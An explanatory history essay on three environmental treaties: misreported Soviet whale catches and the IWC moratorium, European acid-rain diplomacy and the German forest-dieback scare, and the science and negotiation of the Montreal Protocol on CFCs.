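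Cheating gave opponents of whaling another good reason to delay. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed roughly 180,000 more whales over several decades than they had reported. In the Southern Hemisphere they had killed more than 48,000 humpbacks and reported fewer than 3,000. The commission had introduced international observers in 1972, but Japan and the Soviet Union, by then the only countries with Antarctic factory fleets, supplied the observers for each other's ships.

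The false records also distorted scientific estimates of whale stocks. Biologists estimate a stock's original size partly from past catches, so unreported kills make the original stock look smaller and the remaining stock look less depleted.

In September 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow commercial hunting of abundant stocks. Japan left on June 30, 2019, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It ended its Antarctic hunt and promised to calculate its quotas using the commission's method.

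The moratorium was still in force in late 2026, when the commission had 89 members. Kämmerer (2026), in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, counts three countries that still hunt whales commercially. At that fall's meeting in Hobart, Australia, Antigua and Barbuda proposed, and St. Lucia co-sponsored, a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling (Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Both countries had voted for the moratorium in 1982. Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day.

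## Acid rain, forest damage and sulfur limits in Europe, 1967–1994

In 1979 West Germany helped keep binding limits out of Europe's first treaty on air pollution. By 1983 it was campaigning for them, after scientists warned that acid rain was killing German forests. Most of the forests survived, and researchers still disagree about how much danger they were in. The evidence that acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavia was much stronger, but it had done little to change German policy.

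### How sulfur crosses borders

Coal and oil contain sulfur, which turns into sulfur dioxide when they burn. Some of this gas settles near the chimney. The rest can stay in the air for days, where it becomes sulfuric acid and falls in rain or snow, often in another country. Nitrogen oxides from power plants and cars form nitric acid in a similar way. Tall chimneys made the air around factories cleaner and cost less than filters, but they spread the sulfur much farther.

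The damage depends on where the acid lands. Limestone neutralizes it, but the bedrock under much of Scandinavia can't, so lakes there turn acidic and their fish die. In soil, the acid releases metals such as aluminum, which can poison roots.

In 1967 Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist, warned in a Stockholm newspaper of a "chemical war" among the nations of Europe. He argued that rain and lakes were becoming more acidic and that sulfur was traveling up to 2,000 kilometers, some of it from Britain to Sweden. He also predicted that fish would decline and forests would grow more slowly. European monitoring stations had recorded the chemistry of rain for years, but his predictions about forests were only hypotheses.

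Sweden presented a study of acid rain at the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm. Sweden and Norway also asked the OECD, an organization of mostly rich Western countries, to investigate. Eleven countries took part, including Britain and West Germany. Researchers combined estimates of each country's emissions with weather records and samples of air and rain to work out where the sulfur went. In 1977 they reported that five of the eleven countries, including Norway and Sweden, received more than half of their sulfur from abroad. *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements* (Sprinz, 1992) reports that Norway imported up to 90 percent of its acid pollution, while Britain exported far more than it received.

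After the OECD study, governments could hardly deny that sulfur crossed borders. They could still dispute how much harm it did.

### A convention without limits

The OECD didn't include the communist countries, several of which were major polluters. In 1975 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed European conferences on the environment, transport and energy. Sprinz thinks Brezhnev wanted to divert attention from the Soviet record on human rights. Scandinavian diplomats took up the proposal and moved the issue to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, to which both blocs belonged.

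The Scandinavians wanted to freeze or reduce sulfur emissions. Britain questioned whether its power plants were harming Scandinavian lakes. West Germany insisted that countries be required to use the best available technology only if it was "economically feasible". Britain and West Germany persuaded the European Community to take their side, over the objections of Denmark and the Netherlands.

Governments signed the resulting Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979. It was a framework convention that stated good intentions but set no required cuts or deadlines. Even so, West Germany signed only under heavy pressure. The OECD's figures had given Norway and Sweden a strong reason to want limits but Britain little reason to accept any, since most of the benefit would go to other countries. The convention did continue and expand the measurement program,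 and set up joint research on the effects of pollution and the cost of reducing it.

### The alarm over German forests

Foresters had known since the 19th century that sulfur dioxide could kill trees near smelters. Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, proposed that it could also kill them far from any chimney. Between 1967 and 1974 he and his colleagues studied forests in the Solling, a range of hills in central Germany, and found that the soil had become strongly acidic, which they attributed mainly to acid from the air. Ulrich hypothesized that the acid released aluminum, which damaged the trees' roots.

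Around the same time, foresters in southern Germany reported that firs were losing their needles. Firs there had suffered similar disease before and recovered, but by 1980 spruces were losing needles too. Several prominent scientists connected these reports with Ulrich's work. In the summer of 1981 the agriculture ministry called 15 experts to Bonn, but they could not agree on an explanation.

That November the West German news magazine Der Spiegel published the first of three articles on the subject, translated as *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981). In it, Ulrich predicted that the first great forests would die within five years and that nobody could save them. The magazine also said that German rain had become more than ten times as acidic in 16 years, but it got this figure by comparing a 1965 measurement from one mountain weather station with a later average for the whole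 country.

According to a history of the debate by von Detten (2010), in *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit*, scientists started the panic that critics later blamed on journalists, and the scientists' warnings were nearly as dramatic as the headlines. In November 1982, 132 experts signed an appeal to the government about air pollution, while admitting that they did not have a complete chain of proof.

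The government's first national survey, based on a questionnaire to forestry offices in the summer of 1982, found damage in 7.7 percent of the forest area. A new survey in 1984 found damage in 56 percent, with 33 percent slightly damaged and 23 percent distinctly damaged. Inspectors judged by eye how much of each tree's foliage was missing compared with a full crown. They counted a loss of 11 to 25 percent as slight damage and anything greater as distinct damage.

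Much of this increase was probably not real. Inspectors received training and sets of photographs before the 1984 survey, and von Detten concludes that they learned to see damage in trees that foresters had previously considered normal. Nobody knew how full a normal crown was, because earlier years had no comparable surveys. Trees can also grow at an average rate with 30 to 60 percent of their foliage missing.

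### Why West Germany changed sides

In June 1982 Sweden held a conference on acidification to mark the tenth anniversary of the UN meeting. The head of the West German delegation surprised the other countries by announcing an ambitious program to cut emissions at home. Sprinz attributes the reversal to early survey results showing damage to about half of German trees and to the rise of the Green party.

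The survey's date makes it a doubtful explanation. The first national survey was completed only in October 1982 and gave a figure of 7.7 percent. A figure of one half fits the 1984 survey much better. In June 1982 the government had foresters' reports and scientists' warnings, but probably no reliable national figures.

The government had already told parliament in a 1978 report that sulfur from tall chimneys might be harming distant forests. The interior ministry had wanted strict rules for power plants in the 1970s, but the energy industry, the economics ministry and the chancellor's office had blocked them. After the alarm of 1981, the agriculture ministry began to support the rules, and officials had a new draft by the spring of 1982. The alarm gave the interior ministry enough political support to pass a measure it already wanted.

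The rules took effect in 1983 and limited the largest plants to 400 milligrams of sulfur dioxide per cubic meter of exhaust gas, so most coal plants needed equipment to remove sulfur. Older plants had to install it within a few years or close.

The Greens entered the West German parliament in March 1983, and the larger parties feared losing voters to them. But the Greens also campaigned against nuclear power and new American missiles, and the government went ahead with both. Unlike those causes, saving the forests had almost everyone's support. All the main parties supported cleaner air, and the clean-air policy survived a change of government in October 1982.

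West Germany's wish to make competitors pay the same costs mattered mainly after it had decided to act. Its power plants then had to buy expensive equipment, and the government pressed the European Community to adopt similar rules. German companies also made the equipment and hoped to sell it abroad. According to *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002), such commercial interest led countries to favor stricter rules on acid rain. That interest helps explain why West Germany wanted an international agreement, but not why it accepted the costs at home first. The Community did not agree on a directive until 1988, and even then it let Greece, Ireland and Portugal increase their emissions.

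With West Germany on their side, the Scandinavian countries could finally get binding limits. In 1983 they proposed a 30 percent cut in sulfur emissions together with West Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Sprinz describes the number as arbitrary, but large enough to matter and small enough to attract other countries. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 required each party to cut either its sulfur emissions or the amount of sulfur crossing its borders by 30 percent from the 1980 level by 1993. The second option mattered mainly to very large countries such as the Soviet Union.

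Signing the protocol did not reliably predict what a country would do. East Germany signed but never passed the laws it needed to comply. Poland refused because it knew it could not afford the cuts. The United States, in the middle of its own dispute over acid rain, also stayed out. Sprinz calculated that European emissions would fall by 18 percent if the parties did only what they had promised and other countries froze their emissions.

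### The forests that did not die

Scientists had expected all the spruce and fir on Baden-Württemberg's permanent observation plots to die by 1990–1992, according to Kandler's *Epidemiological Evaluation of the Development of Waldsterben in Germany*. ("Waldsterben" means forest death.) A forestry body predicted that foresters would have to cut an extra 10 million cubic meters of timber in 1984, about a fifth of the normal harvest. Neither prediction came true. Between 1984 and 2007, the share of the forest with distinct damage ranged from 18 to 31 percent, with no clear trend.

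One explanation is that the forests were never about to die, as Otto Kandler argues in *The air pollution/forest decline connection*. Tree deaths did not increase, and forests were growing faster than before. In the publicly owned forests of Baden-Württemberg, the volume of standing timber, its annual growth and the harvest all rose by almost 20 percent in 20 years. In Bavaria, a forest official estimated in 1924 that 21 to 51 percent of the forest in various regions was endangered or diseased, which is not very different from what surveys found in the 1980s.

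Kandler also found little sign that pollution had caused the thin crowns. A study of 7,016 survey sites found that damage was related to the age of the trees and the elevation, but not to sulfur or nitrogen pollution. Crowns were fullest on acidic soils, the opposite of what one would expect from Ulrich's hypothesis. In one experiment, researchers watered part of an 80-year-old spruce stand with acid rain for six years and spread lime on another part. After eight years, the acid-treated trees looked slightly better than untreated ones, and the limed trees slightly worse.

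Kandler was not neutral, since he had proposed in 1983 that microbes were causing the damage. And a single experiment on one kind of soil can't show what acid does everywhere. But his evidence as a whole makes the prediction of rapid, widespread forest death very hard to defend.

The other explanation is that governments averted some of the damage. Germany's sulfur dioxide emissions eventually fell by nearly 90 percent from their 1980 level, and foresters spread lime to neutralize the soil. In the Ore Mountains, on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, pollution from brown coal did kill spruce forests along the ridge. Even Kandler accepts this, although he regards it as ordinary smoke damage, which West Germany had already largely brought under control.

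The cuts came too late to explain why Ulrich's forecast failed. He expected the first great forests to die by 1986. Many older power plants had not yet installed the new equipment by then, and acidic soils recover slowly. The cuts more plausibly prevented damage that would have taken decades to appear.

By the early 1990s many scientists had replaced Ulrich's aluminum hypothesis with the view that several stresses, including drought, poor soil, pests and pollution, together damaged forests. A 1996 study of 12 countries reported increasing forest growth, but scientists disagreed about whether this meant the trees were healthy. Von Detten reports that a 2007 review of the field left open whether forests would have died over large areas without the emission cuts, and he doubts that anyone will ever know.

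In 1983 the German government's council of environmental advisers warned it not to rest the case for sulfur controls on a single explanation of the forest damage, because that explanation might turn out to be wrong. Sulfur dioxide also harmed people's health, lakes and buildings, so the controls could be worthwhile even if the forests had never been in danger.

### Why Britain stayed out

Britain had taken part in the OECD program and had much the same evidence about Scandinavian lakes as West Germany. At the 1982 conference, the British delegate said the costs of cutting emissions were hard to justify because nobody could be sure the cuts would work. Britain's environment department, a parliamentary committee and some of its scientists wanted to go further than a 30 percent cut by the end of the century. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher chose a much more cautious policy, and Britain did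 not sign the Helsinki Protocol.

Uncertainty was only part of the reason Britain did not join the protocol. Removing sulfur from coal plant exhaust was expensive. Britain had also reduced its emissions considerably in the 1970s, but it would have received no credit for this because the protocol measured cuts from 1980. The wind carried much of Britain's sulfur out to sea or to other countries, and the British public had no comparable fear of losing its forests.

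The two countries therefore differed more in what they believed about damage at home than in what they knew about Scandinavia. Britain was more willing to limit nitrogen oxides, which its officials thought were a greater danger to the British environment and cheaper to control. In 1988 it accepted a protocol that froze those emissions.

Britain's objection to the Helsinki Protocol had some merit, because nobody had shown that a 30 percent cut in sulfur emissions was the right amount to protect a lake, or that every country should make the same cut.

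### Critical loads and the Oslo Protocol

The 1988 nitrogen protocol committed governments to base later limits on critical loads. A critical load is the most pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. This assumes there is a safe threshold. Scientists had been unable to establish one for fallout radiation, but there is good reason to expect one for acid, because rock and soil can neutralize a certain amount each year.

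Suppose two valleys each receive 15 kilograms of sulfur per hectare a year. One lies on limestone and can absorb 40 kilograms, so it needs no protection. The other lies on granite and can absorb only 5, its critical load. A 30 percent cut would reduce the sulfur falling on the granite valley to 10.5 kilograms, still more than twice that load. Protecting it completely would take a cut of two thirds.

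Suppose governments agree to close 60 percent of the gap by removing 6 of the 10 excess kilograms. Country A is responsible for 10 of the 15 kilograms that reach the granite valley and can remove each one for $10 million. Country B is responsible for the other 5, which cost $30 million each to remove. If both countries cut by 40 percent, A removes 4 kilograms and B removes 2, for a total of $100 million. If A removes all 6, the valley gets the same protection for $60 million, but A may reasonably object to paying the full amount.

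To make this calculation for the whole of Europe, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which was near Vienna and had members from both blocs. The model combined each country's emissions and costs with the paths sulfur took through the air and a map of critical loads. Given a target for protecting ecosystems, it could find the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet it.

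Negotiators could not get the target from the model and had to choose it themselves. In some places no available technology would have reduced sulfur to the critical load, and cutting emissions as far as possible everywhere would have been very expensive. The negotiators used as a guide a plan to close at least 60 percent of the gap between the sulfur that fell in 1990 and the critical loads. They then bargained over each country's cuts and deadlines.

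The resulting Oslo Protocol of June 1994 set a different sulfur limit for each country. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 83 percent from the 1980 level by 2000. Britain signed this time and agreed to an 80 percent cut, but had until 2010 to make it. Basing limits on the effects of emissions was closer to the British approach to regulation, as Sprinz had noted two years earlier. The cuts had also become cheaper for Britain, because its newly privatized power companies were replacing coal with natural gas.

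## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1992

Unlike the sulfur in acid rain, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) stay in the air for decades and spread around the planet, so a country that releases them damages the ozone layer over its own territory as well as everyone else's. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. By the end of 1992, the richer countries had agreed to end almost all use of them by 1996.

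The ozone hole that British scientists reported in 1985 explains the second decision much better than the first.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms. Most ozone forms in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometers up, where ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms and some of these attach to other O₂ molecules. Ozone makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, but it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

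In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades. This didn't seem urgent, because scientists knew of hardly any chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a large source. Unlike most gases, CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, and the same stability made them safe and useful in refrigerators and spray cans. Molina and Rowland concluded that CFCs slowly drift up into the stratosphere, where the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off their chlorine atoms.

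A free chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a single oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle. It may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound, such as hydrogen chloride, that does not destroy ozone.

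### The spray can bans

Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans at a press conference. They warned that losing 10 percent of the ozone layer could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

The manufacturers began asking what happened to their gases before the scientists did. In 1972 DuPont, the world's largest producer, invited its competitors to discuss the question, noting that almost a billion pounds of the chemicals escaped into the air every year. Nineteen companies then set up a fund that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories. But once the theory threatened sales, producers took out full-page newspaper advertisements questioning it,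 and a trade magazine called Aerosol Age suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. Andersen and colleagues, who worked on the treaty and have little sympathy for this campaign, still consider the companies' research money important.

Several American companies, including SC Johnson and Gillette, broke with the rest of the industry and advertised spray cans without CFCs. By the time the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, almost every American manufacturer had stopped using them. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed bans too. The other propellants were cheaper, so these governments gave up little by acting on an unproven theory. The rest of Europe kept using CFCs, even though European companies were selling spray cans without them in the United States.

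American law also set a low standard of proof. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health or welfare. The agency did not have to show that any ozone had disappeared.

### Falling estimates and a convention without limits

After the bans, the danger seemed to shrink. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in 1984, as chemists measured the speed of the reactions more accurately. According to Robert Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s but let the program lapse until 1986.

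Meanwhile, governments were negotiating a treaty under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home, and European producers had enough spare capacity to keep increasing output for years under the Community's proposal.

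The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits. It committed governments to share research and data, and it mentioned CFCs only in an annexed list of substances that might affect the ozone layer. But the conference also adopted a resolution on a CFC protocol, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985). The resolution, available on the Dutch government's legal database, Overheid.nl, authorized a later conference to adopt the protocol "if possible in 1987". The Vienna conference also asked negotiators to take into account a forthcoming scientific assessment from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In a declaration recorded by UNEP, Japan said that even the decision to continue working on a protocol should wait for scientific advice.

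Governments had therefore set the timetable that led to Montreal two months before the British paper on the ozone hole came out.

### The readings from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since 1956. It used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that measures how much ultraviolet light gets through the atmosphere. Scientists use that measurement to calculate how much ozone lies overhead and give the result in Dobson units. A hundred units would make a layer one millimeter thick at ground-level pressure and temperature.

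Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and had to check years of handwritten readings by earlier staff. In *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from the British government's research funding body, UKRI, he recalls planning to show visitors at an open day that ozone had not changed and that they could go on using their spray cans. The readings showed instead that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the October ozone layer over Halley was about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades, at roughly 200 Dobson units instead of 300.

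Accounts of the Antarctic ozone loss give different percentages partly because they compare different years. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, a 1986 paper by Susan Solomon and colleagues, averaged ozone levels for the Octobers of 1980 to 1984 and found them 30 percent below their earlier level. Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, puts the spring loss at about 40 percent compared with the 1960s.

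Shanklin published the results with Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner in May 1985. Japanese scientists had reported low spring readings from their own Antarctic station the year before, but did not recognize their importance. The British team's unusually long record helped it show that the decline was more than one or two odd years. The team also blamed CFCs, though Andersen and colleagues point out that the paper had no proof of the cause.

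An American satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978, but the models delayed the discovery of the hole by giving scientists a reason to doubt the satellite's very low readings. NASA scientists later explained that the software flagged these readings as doubtful and kept them. They had noticed the flags in 1984, but a ground instrument at the South Pole, which turned out to have been on the wrong setting, showed normal ozone. Benedick told the Senate a popular version of the story, in which computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. This is at best half true, because in 1986 NASA scientists published satellite measurements of the Antarctic spring going back to 1979, which they could not have done if the software had thrown the readings away. Benedick was not an expert on the instruments, and he also wrongly says that the Halley readings came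 from balloons.

### Why the models could not produce a hole

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, criticized the habit of treating results from models of the chemistry in a single column of air at 30 degrees north as global estimates. These models predicted only small changes in total ozone for at least the next decade.

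A global average could easily hide the hole. Satellites showed that it covered about 20 million square kilometers, or 4 percent of the Earth's surface. If that region loses a third of its ozone for two months, the global annual average falls by only about 0.2 percent.

The models also lacked the right chemistry, so more detailed maps would not have been enough. The reactions that Molina and Rowland described need single oxygen atoms, which are scarce at 15 to 20 kilometers, where the Antarctic ozone was disappearing. Scientists also expected most of the chlorine there to be tied up in two fairly harmless gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

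Solomon's group proposed that clouds explained the ozone loss over Antarctica. In the dark Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the continent and keep out warmer air. The stratosphere inside this vortex cools to below −78°C, cold enough for clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react and release chlorine as Cl₂. The nitrogen stays in the particles, so it can't bind the chlorine again.

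When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into single atoms, which attack ozone and become ClO. There are hardly any single oxygen atoms to turn the ClO back into chlorine, but there is now so much ClO that its molecules react with each other. Sunlight breaks up the product and frees both chlorine atoms:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The destruction continues until the air warms, the clouds disappear and the vortex breaks up later in the spring. Ozone-rich air then flows in.

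In 1986 CFCs were still only one of several proposed causes of the ozone hole. Some scientists thought that air currents had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Others suspected that a peak in the sun's activity had produced nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. If either group was right, a treaty on CFCs would do nothing about the hole.

### What the negotiators relied on

Formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986. According to Benedick, the negotiators' common ground was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the assessment they were to use under the Vienna resolution. About 150 scientists from several countries, including the main CFC-producing countries, had worked on it together for more than a year. At Geneva in 1959, American and Soviet seismologists had split along national lines over how to read the same earthquake data. It was harder for a government to counter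 the joint ozone assessment with a different account from its own experts.

The assessment contained almost no evidence that harm had begun. Thirty years of measurements showed no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no worldwide loss for at least another 20 years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The available measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.

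Governments therefore had to decide whether to act on a prediction that depended heavily on how fast emissions grew. If emissions grew by 3 percent a year, they would double in less than 24 years, and most of the CFCs released in that time would still be in the air.

The 12-member European Community and the United States drew different conclusions from the same assessment. Britain, France and West Germany each had a large CFC producer, and company executives often served on European delegations. Benedick says his team once came across an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

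American companies were more willing to accept regulation. In September 1986 their main lobbying group accepted international controls, and DuPont said it would support a limit on the growth of emissions. The companies had already lost much of their market for CFCs in spray cans, and they preferred rules that also bound their European competitors. Members of Congress were also proposing to restrict imports from countries without CFC controls.

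In 1987, President Ronald Reagan's administration nearly abandoned American support for strong controls. Opponents of the controls suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed the suggestion, and Reagan decided in favor of controls.

The protocol froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and required a cut of 50 percent by the end of the century. It also froze the use of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between an American proposal for cuts of about 95 percent and the Community's preference for a freeze or a much smaller cut. Like the 30 percent cut in the Helsinki Protocol on sulfur, it did not come from a calculation of what would solve the problem.

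### The claim that the hole caused the treaty

British accounts give the hole much more credit. UKRI says the research "led directly" to the protocol. Shanklin believes governments acted quickly because scientists could show them a picture of the hole and because the public feared skin cancer.

Benedick and the British research bodies each have an interest in their version, since crediting the treaty to foresight makes the negotiators look better and crediting it to a discovery does the same for the discoverers and their funders. The timetable set at Vienna supports Benedick's version, as does the British government's continued opposition to strong controls after its own scientists had found the hole. Benedick also says that the government stopped paying for the Antarctic ozone work in 1985 for political reasons, and that the American chemical industry's research fund made up the difference.

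The hole may still have influenced governments before September 1987. It brought the ozone layer back into the news after years of falling estimates, and it showed that the models could be badly wrong. Ministers who read about it may have been more willing to accept precautions, whatever was in the official papers. This is a much weaker claim than "led directly", and confirming it would require cabinet minutes or private letters.

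The best-known attempt to measure the effect is Deloitte's *A report on the economic and social impact of selected NERC-funded research* (2015). It suggests that without the British discovery, the hole might have gone unnoticed for another five to ten years, which would have delayed the treaty by the same amount. NERC, the research council that runs the British Antarctic Survey, paid for the study. The estimate came from the Survey's staff, and Deloitte says it did not check the information it received.

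The estimate contains two guesses, and the first, about the discovery, is probably too long. Japanese scientists had already published low readings and NASA was investigating its own, so somebody would very likely have connected them within a year or two.

The second guess is that finding the hole later would have delayed the treaty by the same amount. Deloitte gives no evidence for this beyond its view that the discovery led to the treaty. Governments were already committed to negotiating in 1987, with an assessment that did not depend on the hole. Without the discovery, they might have signed a weaker protocol, or signed a year or two later, but it is hard to see why they would have waited until 1992 or 1997. The estimate makes more sense for what happened next, because the aircraft flights into the hole could only follow its discovery.

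### The flights of 1987

In August and September 1987, while diplomats were finishing the protocol, scientists flew two research aircraft from southern Chile into the Antarctic vortex. One was a converted U-2 spy plane that could reach the altitude where the ozone was disappearing.

If rising air had caused the hole, the instruments should have detected gases from the lower atmosphere at unusual heights, and if solar activity had caused it, a great deal of nitrogen oxides. They detected neither, and nitrogen oxides were unusually scarce, as the cloud theory required. Inside the vortex there was at least a hundred times as much ClO as in normal air at that height.

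On August 23 the plane recorded high levels of ClO, but most of the ozone was still there. By September 16, the day governments signed the protocol, much of it was gone. As the plane crossed into the vortex that day, ozone fell wherever ClO rose, and in many places this held even for small changes. Preliminary results came out about two weeks later.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists organized by NASA and other agencies, published its review of all the earlier measurements. It attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs and halons, and found that ozone had decreased by about 2 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986 over the latitudes of the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The models behind the protocol had predicted neither the hole nor this wider decline. Northern Hemisphere governments now had evidence of ozone loss over their own voters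 as well as over Antarctica.

Benedick says CFCs and halons were now "implicated beyond dispute", while Falkner says the panel did not present conclusive evidence. UNEP's 1989 synthesis for governments is a better guide to what scientists were willing to sign. It stated that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that chlorine and bromine chemicals, most of them man-made, were responsible for the ozone hole. This wording is confident but leaves room for doubt. The causes of the smaller northern ozone losses were less certain.

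### Why half was not enough

A cut of 50 percent could not have stopped CFCs from building up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the air holds 10 million tons of a CFC. Each year 1 percent of it breaks down and industry releases another million tons, so the stock grows by 900,000 tons. If industry halves its emissions, the stock still grows by 400,000 tons a year. Emissions would have to fall by 90 percent just to keep it steady.

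Holding the stock steady would not have been enough either. The atmosphere naturally contains about 0.6 parts per billion of chlorine. The hole appeared only after chlorine passed 2 parts per billion, and by 1988 the concentration had reached 3. Scientists now said that at that level the hole would return every year indefinitely. Closing it would require chlorine to fall by a third. In the invented example, a fall of that size would take about 40 years even if all emissions stopped at once.

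DuPont changed its position within days of the Trends Panel's report. On March 4, 1988, its chairman had written to three senators that the scientific evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The panel reported on March 15, and on March 24 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Its managers gave the new evidence as their reason, and the timing supports their explanation, because little else had changed in those three weeks. DuPont had also promised publicly in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger.

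Falkner thinks the science alone can't explain DuPont's decision. Most CFC users saw the same report and still defended the 50 percent cut. DuPont also had less to lose than its size suggests, since CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue and earned below-average profits. It expected that leading the way would give it more say over the timetable. These motives may explain why DuPont moved before others did, but it already had most of them before March 1988.

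### How the treaty could tighten

A two-thirds vote of the parties can speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, provided the majority includes enough of the important countries. Such an adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, without ratification. Under the whaling convention, by contrast, a government can escape a new rule by objecting to it. Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

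The protocol also weights each chemical by how much ozone a ton of it destroys. A ton of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tons of CFC-11, and a country may decide which CFCs to cut first. Chlorine has the same effect on ozone whichever CFC it comes from, so this shared unit caused none of the harm the blue whale unit had caused in whaling.

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, set up panels in 1988 to advise the parties on the state of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, the available technology and the costs. He let people from industry and the military join the technology panel, particularly if their organizations were already trying to give up CFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, governments could not censor the panels' findings. In 1989 the technology panel reported that it was possible to cut the five CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. Before the 1992 meeting, a UNEP document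 compared the effects of several possible timetables for negotiators.

Trade rules put pressure on countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, and later had to stop selling to them too. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy or sell. The rules worked well partly because the first members included almost all the large producers.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but many still saw no reason to join. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that this was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution". In London in June 1990, governments created a fund to pay developing countries for the additional cost of replacing CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had had access to evidence of the ozone hole since 1985, so the money probably influenced them more than the evidence did.

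Governments meeting in London also agreed to end the use of the five CFCs by 2000 and added other chemicals to the list. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 and set a 1994 deadline for halons. New measurements were showing larger ozone losses, and the technology panel had reported that CFC use was falling about three years ahead of schedule. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Falkner quotes, names these two developments as the main causes of the revisions.

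### Who controlled the substitutes

Governments could set deadlines, but they never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves. Falkner argues that this gave companies "technological power". Because companies decided which chemicals to develop, they largely determined what negotiators believed was possible.

His best evidence concerns hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do. Chemical companies had invested heavily in them and wanted to sell them for decades. In London, governments adopted only a voluntary goal of ending their use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen they set binding limits, but the United States won an exception until 2030 for air conditioners in large buildings. The leading HCFC makers, DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem, got much of what they wanted.

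The producers did not always get their way, because their customers could find other alternatives. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical companies considered the hardest CFC to replace. In 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced that a cleaner made from citrus fruit could replace it, and other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tons in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In Germany the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator factory to build a model cooled by hydrocarbons. By 1996 such models had 90 percent of the country's household market, a serious setback for the chemical company Hoechst, which had hoped to sell its own substitute.

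Replacing CFCs was also fairly cheap. In 1987 experts working for the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. For a refrigerator holding 200 grams of coolant, that would add about 50 cents to $1.40 to its cost, although manufacturers also had to redesign their equipment. The change was harder for car makers, who persuaded the US government to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for an extra year because 140 million cars had air conditioners that still used them.

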